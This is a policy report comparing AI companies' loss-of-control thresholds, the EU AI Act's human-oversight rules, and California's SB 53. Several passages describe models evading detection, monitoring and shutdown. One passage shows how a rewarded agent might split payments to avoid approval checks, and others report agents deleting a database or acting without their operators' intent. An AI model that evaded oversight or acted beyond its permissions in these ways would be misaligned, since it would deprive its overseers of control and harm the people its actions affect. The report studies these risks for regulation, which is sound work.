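| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | Anthropic describes the systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in published Risk Reports |
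| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Central logs of all critical development work, which AI helps to analyse; systematic tests of the model's behaviour; outside review of the Risk Report |
| OpenAI: loss of control, tier 2 | The model roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning | No deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
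| OpenAI: loss of control, tier 3 | The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect | The same rule |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | The company cannot rule out that the model, without extra safeguards, would significantly undermine human control | Periodic risk assessments that include risky internal uses; further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
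| Google DeepMind: research acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A safety case and internal approval before external or high-risk internal deployment; strong protection against theft |
| Google DeepMind: research automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | The same, with even stronger protection against theft recommended |

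Unlike METR's threshold, none of these is set in hours, and they measure different things. OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems also depends on how much people rely on the systems and what the systems can access, so a company could cross it by giving the same model more work. A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level only once progress inside the company has sped up.

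The companies also differ in how they treat uncertainty. A model reaches OpenAI's upper tiers only if it can escape detection, and such a model could hide that ability from its testers. Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by setting its first level at the point where it cannot rule out the danger. According to its framework, OpenAI has sometimes done the same in practice, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

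It is also becoming harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that a confident answer increasingly required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It has since rewritten the threshold and revised it twice, and it acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In one revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant. It chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, but another company could just as reasonably decide the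 opposite.

In its newer framework, OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement. Its older *Preparedness Framework* sets measurable thresholds for self-improvement, which it links to human control of AI. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company put evading safeguards, self-replication and preventing shutdown into a new group of "research" categories. These behaviours are the closest to the Code's definition of loss of control. The newer framework's tiers go further than a research category, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure whether a model is "broadly equivalent to an expert human". OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds but does not use that phrase for loss of control.

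Google DeepMind has moved towards firmer commitments. In the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the levels for misalignment were "intended for illustration only" and had no criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 edition has such criteria, but they require safeguards on a model's use only before external deployment and high-risk internal deployment. A model that has reached a threshold can therefore stay in development without these safeguards if the company considers its parameters secure enough. Whether the criteria are consistent with Measure 4.2, which also covers development, depends on whether a model can pose an unacceptable risk before either kind of deployment.

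None of the three companies requires human approval of a model's actions as a condition of crossing a threshold. Anthropic comes closest, with a plan that aims for "eyes on everything" in its internal development, but AI systems will do much of that monitoring by analysing the logs.

### Why the Code leaves the thresholds to developers

The drafters wrote in a recital that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and the history of these frameworks supports this view. METR raised a threshold fivefold within three months. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. If a regulation had fixed the research tier at eight hours in 2025, it would soon have covered either too many models or the wrong ones. The AI Act's training-compute threshold, which the drafting chairs wanted the Commission to update, already has this problem.

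Rigid rules can also make testing worse. In its original policy, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment every three months. It found that this schedule led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic has an interest in fewer deadlines, but its complaint is believable, since developing a good test of a new capability can easily take longer than three months.

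Developers also have information that nobody else has, such as how a model reasons in versions the public never uses and how much work it does for their own researchers. For automated research, Google DeepMind treats its own rate of progress as evidence of what its models can do, because it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does to speed up AI development with them. A regulator couldn't collect that evidence without the company's help.

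These arguments show that people with access to the models need to revise the thresholds often, but they do not quite show that the companies should have the final say. The AI Office could in principle set the tiers itself, using the reports it receives, and update them every few months. The more practical obstacle is staffing. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, the chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for the AI Office. An authority that short of staff would probably set worse thresholds than the companies do.

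### Self-set limits and the word "appropriate"

The obvious objection is that a company can move a limit when its models approach it. The Code does not forbid this, but the company has to explain the change to the AI Office. Sometimes the company has to add a new tier, because Measure 4.1 requires one that its models have not reached. Adding a tier above the old one is harmless if the old safeguards stay in place. Replacing the old tier with a higher one may not be, and an outsider may find it difficult to tell whether the company did so to correct a mistake or because the old limit was inconvenient.

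A company also decides whether its models have reached a limit. Several specialists quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face appeared to show that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. Even if the specialists were right, the decision to pause still lay with OpenAI. The pledge was also not in the document OpenAI wrote for the Code, and OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires, so breaking the pledge would not automatically breach the Code.

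Companies sometimes apply their limits against their own interests. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, after rating earlier models one level lower. Such announcements count in favour of the system, but they depend on the company's willingness to make them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, similarly criticises Google DeepMind's framework because it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

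Competition weakens self-set limits further. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own because, if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Each position makes sense for a single company, but together they allow safeguards to settle at a level that no company would have chosen as safe, which is a good reason to have a law.

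The Code could supply that law, because Measure 4.2 has no exception for what competitors do. But it depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can meet that standard through best practices, meaning the methods that providers accept as the best available, or through something more advanced. An inspector who thinks a safeguard is too weak therefore has to show what would have worked better, often with evidence that the company holds. The five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is easier to check, because once it is clear when the company learned of the breach, the inspector only has to count the days until it reported.

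Vague wording can also help the regulator. If monitoring software kept failing to stop a particular kind of model, the AI Office could argue that human approval of the model's riskier actions had become necessary, and therefore appropriate. The recital on interpreting the Code by its purpose supports that argument. Measure 5.1 could thus come to require human oversight without any change to its text, but the AI Office would have to establish that duty case by case.

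### Reviews of the Code

The chairs expected the Code to need revision. When the Commission published it in July 2025, the chairs asked the Commission to announce a mechanism for regular reviews, "such as every 2 years", with contributions from independent experts. They also wanted continuous guidance from the AI Office between reviews and, for very rare cases only, a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately.

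The Commission accepted the interval. Its questions and answers on the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, say that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 is closer to the continuous guidance the chairs had in mind. It explains how to interpret the existing text and offers a checklist for allocating responsibilities, but does not revise the Code.

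Two years is a long time in this field. Signatories must reassess their frameworks more often, at least every 12 months and sooner after a serious incident that casts doubt on them. This keeps the thresholds current, but it also lets companies revise their frameworks several times before the AI Office revises the rules.

### What a provider cannot see

The Code's scope creates a limitation that more frequent reviews would not fix. A recital confines the safety chapter to model providers and excludes AI systems. Providers need to consider only the surrounding systems they can reasonably foresee, and to document only those they know about. Their duty to monitor a model inside a product applies to their own products.

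A research-group head might approve forty of her email agent's requests over lunch without reading them. The model's provider may have tested the model carefully, placed it below every tier and released it with sensible safeguards. If another firm built the email product, the provider may receive only text that doesn't show whether a person read the drafts before they were sent. It can publish advice on supervision or write conditions into its licence, but it has no practical way to check that her university follows them. The safety chapter places no duties on the firm that built the email product, which could record how quickly she approves each request, or on the university, which could give her time to read them.

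## A legal duty of human oversight: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act impose duties on the companies that the Code's safety chapter leaves out. Article 14 requires the firm that builds a product around a model to make it possible for people to oversee the product, and Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the product to assign suitable people to oversee it. But both duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and EU lawmakers have postponed both duties until at least December 2027.

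### What the provider has to build in

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so providers cannot use it to excuse poor testing.

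Article 14 allows a provider to build oversight measures into its product, specify measures for its customers to carry out, or do both, but it must identify the measures before the product goes on sale. Suppose a company sells a recruitment agent that reads applications, ranks the candidates, books interviews and sends rejections. The company could build in a screen that shows why a candidate ranked low, or a hold on every rejection until a recruiter releases it. It could also specify that customers reread a sample of rejected applications each week.

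The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". If the agent only suggests a ranking, a recruiter still makes the decision, and a clear display of reasons may be enough. If it rejects applicants overnight by itself, the provider would need something stronger, such as the hold on rejections. Context matters because a recruiter may be able to check the agent's work on 20 applications but not on 5,000. Article 14 doesn't specify how much oversight each degree of autonomy requires, so the provider decides first and an authority may later disagree.

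### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table apply them to the recruitment agent.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the agent handles foreign qualifications poorly, and notices when it rejects an unusual share of applicants |
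| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much | She reads some applications before she looks at the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 indicates a strong candidate or only a complete form |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She moves a rejected candidate back to the shortlist |
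| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She halts the agent without leaving interviews half booked |

The provider has to help people stay aware of automation bias, but someone can know about the tendency and still follow the machine. A later section covers experiments on how well overseers perform. Every item on the list concerns what people are able to do, so a recruiter who could override any ranking but never looks at one has all five abilities on paper. With one exception, Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to approve an action before it happens.

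### The two-person check

The exception concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A stadium that lawfully used such a system could not turn a visitor away if only one guard had confirmed the match.

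The requirement that two people confirm a match is the most precise rule in Article 14, since an inspector can check whether they did. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and a false match in those fields can deprive people of their liberty.

Article 26 provides some protection in criminal investigations. Police who use such a system on recorded material to search for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or a suitable administrative authority, which they must request in advance or within 48 hours. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based on the match alone. But the authorisation only controls when police may use the system and does not require a second person to check the match.

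### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so if those instructions call for a weekly sample of rejected applications, the employer has to arrange one. It can still decide how to organise its own staff.

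The deployer must monitor the system too. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people who are subject to decisions in the Act's listed areas that such a system is involved.

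"Authority" may be the most useful word in Article 26, because it gives an employee legal grounds to stop a system that her manager wants to keep running. "Support" is vaguer. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from a US nonprofit, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may change any placement but has only forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. She sees a one-line reason beside each name and cannot tell what the ranking left out.

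The clerk's position looks fine on an organisational chart. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies tend to point to such a chart and assume it is enough. If the housing tool is high-risk, an authority would have to argue that twelve seconds per applicant falls short of the support Article 26 requires, although the article does not mention time. That argument seems strong, but no authority can rely on it until the duty applies.

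An authority also has to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The clerk would pass a checklist, because her employer has named her, trained her and given her the power to change the list. An experimenter could instead insert plainly wrong rankings into her morning list and count how many she corrects. This would be much better evidence, but no authority could afford to collect it from every deployer, so authorities would probably have to reserve experiments for the riskiest systems.

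### When an agent becomes high-risk

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, and a general-purpose model is not a high-risk system in itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws regulate, or if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III. These areas include employment, education and the administration of justice.

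Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the work it does, as Nannini and colleagues show for several common types:

| Type of agent | Typical work | When it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks applicants, books interviews, drafts rejections | From the start, because selecting job applicants is a listed use |
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | When it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
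| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | When it assesses creditworthiness |
| Programming | Writes, tests and deploys code | They list no high-risk use |
| Sales and marketing | Drafts messages, runs advertising campaigns | They list no high-risk use |

A system's autonomy does not affect whether Article 14 applies to it. The unattended agent that deleted a company's customer database was highly autonomous, but Article 14 requires nothing of its provider because maintaining an ordinary company's software is not a listed purpose. A simple tool that ranks job applicants is covered, even if it cannot take actions such as sending email.

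Even in a listed area, a system can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. An agent that only files applications by date might be exempt. The provider makes this assessment itself, but has to document it and register the system in an EU database.

In July 2026 lawmakers also narrowed the high-risk category for agents inside regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, excludes systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. An agent in a medical device could therefore avoid high-risk status if it only drafted shift reports, but not if its errors could change a patient's dose.

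General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their users choose the task. Suppose the research-group head tells her email agent to rank the applicants for a postdoctoral post. Evaluating job candidates is a listed use. If the firm that sold the agent had marketed it for recruitment, the firm would owe the duties in Article 14 and the university would owe those in Article 26. If the firm had sold it only as an email assistant, the university could owe the provider's duties, because Article 25 assigns them to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

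It is unclear whether one typed instruction is enough to change a product's intended purpose. This matters because any employee can give such an instruction without telling the university's lawyers. IAPP writes that classification depends on both a system's intended purpose and how an organisation actually deploys it, and recommends keeping an approved note explaining each classification. That advice is sensible for a product with a settled use, but much harder to follow for an agent that gets new tasks every day.

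The July amendments require the original provider to give a new provider its technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the university responsible for building oversight into a product it cannot examine. The university's only practical option would then be not to use the agent for recruitment, which may be what lawmakers wanted.

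The same amendments added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify products. Authorities use the list to help decide which bodies are qualified to assess such systems. It does not affect which agents need human oversight.

### The postponement

The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, lawmakers adopted an amending act that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, identifies the amending act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Lawmakers said that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

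This is a reasonable explanation for postponing Article 14, since a provider may have to redesign its product if a standard appears a year after the product goes on sale. It is less convincing for Article 26, because an employer does not need a technical standard to give a recruiter the time and authority to overrule an agent.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to a recital, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before then can keep selling others of the same type and model. A company that releases a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without the required oversight features. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

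Few agents keep the same design for long, so this exemption may matter less than it seems. Replacing the underlying model would plausibly count as a significant change, though the text leaves this unclear. The exemption does give providers an incentive to keep an old and perhaps less reliable model in place, since doing so could let them avoid the oversight duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act in November 2026.

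### The case for a duty

The best reason for a legal duty is that it falls on the firm that builds the product and the organisation that uses it, and both can supervise an agent in ways the model's provider cannot. Without such a duty, an employer that pays people to check its agent has higher costs than competitors that don't. Compensation after the event is also a poor remedy for an applicant who was rejected and never learned why.

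Events in 2026 strengthened the case. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the UK Parliament, the minister for AI described several incidents from that summer in which agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended (Narayan, 2026). Operators had typically given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further involvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had all reported such cases. If organisations with this much expertise can miss what their agents are doing, an ordinary employer probably can too. But the incidents support monitoring any long-running agent, whatever its purpose, which Article 14 does not require.

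The European Commission's advisers have recommended something closer to this. On 16 November 2026, its chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that the EU should enforce its existing laws without weakening them. They say lower-risk uses can advance quickly, but they want stricter tests, closer human oversight and better safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments".

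This recommendation is broader than the Act because it joins its conditions with "or". If each condition is sufficient, an agent that works alone for days, or one that can delete a database, needs stronger oversight even if its purpose is not on any list. These criteria suit agents better than a list of purposes, because the damage an agent can do depends largely on its tools and on how long it runs unattended. They are also harder to apply, since an employer can look up recruitment in Annex III, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether an agent is "highly autonomous". The statement is advice and does not change the Act, whose high-risk rules lawmakers had postponed four months earlier.

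The UK's Andy Burnham made a similar appeal outside the EU in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November. He called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. That principle is closer to the Code's idea of loss of control than to Article 14's requirement for human oversight, since a company can retain full control of an agent that nobody is watching.

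DG Humana asks whose agency the Commission's advisers want to protect when they speak of "human agency". They could mean the agency of the company that runs a system, the employee who oversees it or the person whose case it decides. The same question applies to Article 14. The article protects a housing applicant mostly through the clerk who oversees the system, so it gives the applicant little protection if the clerk has only twelve seconds to review the case.

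### The criticism that Article 14 does not fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's oversight provisions seem ill-suited to systems "intended to operate largely independently of humans". They say much AI regulation treats a system as a fixed object that affects the world through a human user, which does not describe agents. Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and ended the month at a loss.

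Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as chief executive. The results in its own offices were much better. But in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

A vending machine is not a high-risk use, so Article 14 would not have applied, but the experiment still illustrates what an overseer would face in a more serious setting. Some of the mistakes were obvious, but the losses also came from many small decisions. An overseer who reviewed the discounts one at a time might have approved each of them and noticed the pattern only in the monthly accounts. Article 14(4) focuses on a system's "output", which the overseer interprets and can override. That approach works better for a single credit score than for a month of transactions.

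The list of abilities relies on two assumptions that are less likely to hold for agents. The first is that people can understand a system's behaviour as it happens. A recruitment agent might search several databases, compare hundreds of documents and exchange messages with candidates before it produces a ranking. The recruiter sees the ranking and perhaps the model's own short explanation, which may not match how the agent reached the result. She could read the full log, but that might take as long as doing the work herself.

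The other assumption is that people can halt or reverse what a system does. A stop button suits a machine that is safe when it stands still. But if a recruiter stops an agent halfway through its work, it may already have rejected some candidates and offered others the same interview slot, and it isn't obvious what a "safe state" would then be. She can put a rejected candidate back on the shortlist, but she can't unsend the rejection, and the candidate may have taken another job by the time she notices the error.

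A good reply is that Article 14 is more flexible than this criticism implies. It requires effective oversight but leaves the method largely to the provider. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output are alternatives, so if nobody can reverse an action, the provider can make the agent wait for approval before taking it. If people cannot effectively oversee an agent under any arrangement, the provider is not allowed to sell it for a high-risk purpose. On this reading, the law fits well enough, and providers must adapt their agents to it.

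A strict reading would remove much of the benefit of using agents in the listed areas, because a recruiter would have to approve most of what her agent does. Under a lenient reading, the clerk's twelve-second checks would count as oversight. The wording of Article 14 supports either reading, and no court has yet had to choose between them. Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore right that the article gives little guidance on agents, particularly on failures that build up over weeks, but the lack of guidance does not show that providers cannot comply.

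It is harder to answer their argument that agents widen the gaps between what the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer each know. Under Article 14, the firm that sells the recruitment agent has to enable a recruiter to understand the agent's limitations. If the firm built the agent on another company's model, it may not know those limitations itself. The amended Act requires a written agreement under which the model's supplier gives the firm the information and technical access it needs to comply, but the supplier cannot tell the firm about limitations it has never tested for.

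### The draft standard and the proposals for agents

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is supposed to supply the missing detail. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. Treating them together makes sense because an overseer needs logs to notice a problem that builds up slowly. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

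It is hard to judge how well the draft answers the criticism, because its contents were still confidential in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 drafts but describe only the scope of this one. They argue from the Act that any standard for Article 14 has to address the gap in oversight that opens when a system carries out many steps by itself. Their argument does not establish that the drafters have found a way to do this.

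They also cite a less hopeful assessment by The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, which expected the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati both work there, so the assessment is not independent confirmation of their criticism. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had arranged to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. In the meantime, providers can consult national guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

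Their analysis goes further than Article 14 in identifying what can go wrong. One danger is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could teach an agent to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid human checks that slow it down. For example, an agent that needs approval for payments above €1,000 might split a larger payment into several small ones, and an overseer who waits for the agent to ask would see nothing unusual.

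An agent's behaviour may also drift after release as it stores memories and adjusts to feedback. A recruitment agent could gradually come to favour applicants who resemble those the company hired before, even though no single ranking looks wrong. If the behaviour moves beyond what the provider anticipated, the change may also count as a substantial modification of the system, which has further legal consequences. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is the strict reading of the law, and it would keep some agents out of recruitment and credit until providers can record how their behaviour changes.

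For agents that can comply, they recommend that the provider first make a complete list of what the agent can do outside its own software, which data and systems it reaches, and whom its actions affect. They also want the limits on an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the model. They propose this mainly for cybersecurity, but it would also help overseers. A model may not follow an instruction to ask before rejecting an applicant, but an email system that won't send a rejection until a recruiter releases it works regardless of what the model has learned. This guarantees that the decision reaches the recruiter, but whether she reads the application still depends on how much time her employer gives her.

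## California's SB 53: missing oversight as part of the definition of catastrophe

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require companies to provide human oversight. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly uses oversight to define a catastrophe, which can include a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI model that no person was meaningfully overseeing. The law makes developers disclose how they manage that risk, but it does not require anyone to watch a model or approve its actions.

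### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Most of its duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", as the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

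| What the model does | Does human oversight matter? |
|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | No |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Yes, there must be "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Evades the control of its developer or user | Only if the model escapes it |

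The statute requires both the harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*, lists the deaths and damage alongside the conduct, as if any one item were enough.

The requirement of a single incident could matter a great deal for agents because they tend to do the same thing in many places. Suppose 40,000 businesses use an agent with a fault that makes it take a total of $30,000 from the customers of each business. The losses add up to $1.2 billion, but the law doesn't settle whether this is one incident or 40,000.

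The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A federal agency could therefore run a lawful cyber operation with no human supervision, and the risk would not count as catastrophic under SB 53.

### Accidents and supervised attacks

The oversight clause seems to leave out most accidents. Suppose a hospital's agent miscalculates doses overnight, nobody checks its work, and 60 patients die. A pharmacist who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter but not murder, and the clause does not list manslaughter. The agent that deleted a company's customer database over a weekend did not steal anything, and its repair attempt was probably not a cyberattack, although the statute does not define that word. That case would probably have fallen outside the definition even if the damage had passed $1 billion.

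The more natural reading of the law is the narrower one, which requires intent as well as outward conduct. On that reading, the law covers little of the harm that ordinary agents do by mistake while nobody is watching. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, could argue that only conduct should count because a model has no intentions in the legal sense. But then every fatal mistake by an unsupervised model would count as murder, and it is hard to believe lawmakers meant that.

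The definition may also leave out some deliberate attacks. If a criminal approves every step of a cyberattack that a model carries out, a human has closely supervised the model, and the statute does not require that human to have good intentions. The Attorney General could still argue that the model evaded its developer's control by ignoring its safeguards, but that argument is weaker if the model had no safeguard against what the criminal asked for.

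### What "meaningful" leaves open

The statute does not explain what makes oversight meaningful. Suppose a security company uses an agent to find weaknesses in a client's network, and an employee must approve each step. He approves 300 requests in an afternoon without reading them. In one of the approved steps, the agent enters the systems of an unrelated payment company, where it wipes servers and causes more than $1 billion in damage.

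Whether the employee provided meaningful oversight depends on whether it requires attention and some understanding, or only the power and opportunity to stop the model. He had the power and opportunity, because he received every request and could have refused any of them, but he paid no attention to what he approved. Requiring attention and understanding is the better reading, because the word "meaningful" would add almost nothing if clicking without reading were enough, and because SB 53 tells courts to interpret the law liberally in light of its purposes. But the developer of the agent's model could argue that the definition applies only when there is "no" meaningful oversight. If an employee read one request in ten and refused a few, a court might hesitate to find that he exercised none.

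The clause on evading control would not fill this gap. The agent asked for permission and got it, so it did not evade control unless it described the step misleadingly. The attack might therefore fall outside the definition because a negligent person approved it, even though it would clearly have met the definition if the company had employed no approver.

This is more of a loophole after an accident than before one. A developer has to assess the foreseeable risks of its model across all potential users, and it can easily foresee that some customers will leave agents unsupervised. One careless employee does not change that assessment, but after an accident he may affect whether the developer has to report it.

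### The wording in SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a different word. *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, from ASIS International, confirms that one of the bill's critical harms involved a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The negligent approver's involvement would not have kept a case outside this definition, because his oversight was limited at best. But almost all oversight of a fast agent is limited, so the definition would also have covered a model whose conscientious supervisor sampled one action in fifty.

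SB 1047 also covered more kinds of conduct. It applied to acts that would be criminal if a human did them, according to Inside Global Tech, whereas SB 53 names four crimes. SB 1047 had a separate category for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives instructions for, so it would have covered such an attack even if a criminal closely supervised the model.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* combined the broader definition with a much stronger duty. It would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Fear of uncontrolled AI was an explicit motive. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially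 resulting in human extinction". The committee also proposed outside audits from 2028.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed similarly after the governor signed it. The December 2025 version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual independent audits. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, shows that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the act unless California's text replaced it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats the phrase "no meaningful human oversight".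 The amended act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Human oversight | "Limited" | "No meaningful" | "No meaningful" |
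| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York may be better placed to settle what "meaningful" requires. Cooley notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, while the agency that administers SB 53 has no similar power. The office could perhaps issue a rule that unread approvals do not count. In California, a court or the legislature will probably have to decide.

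### What developers have to publish

SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. Among other subjects, the framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security of model parameters and response to incidents.

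One of the required subjects is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company chooses what those mechanisms are. It could write that its research agents work without supervision and that software scans their logs every night. If that was true, and the framework covered the other subjects, the company would have met its duty without assigning anyone to watch the agents.

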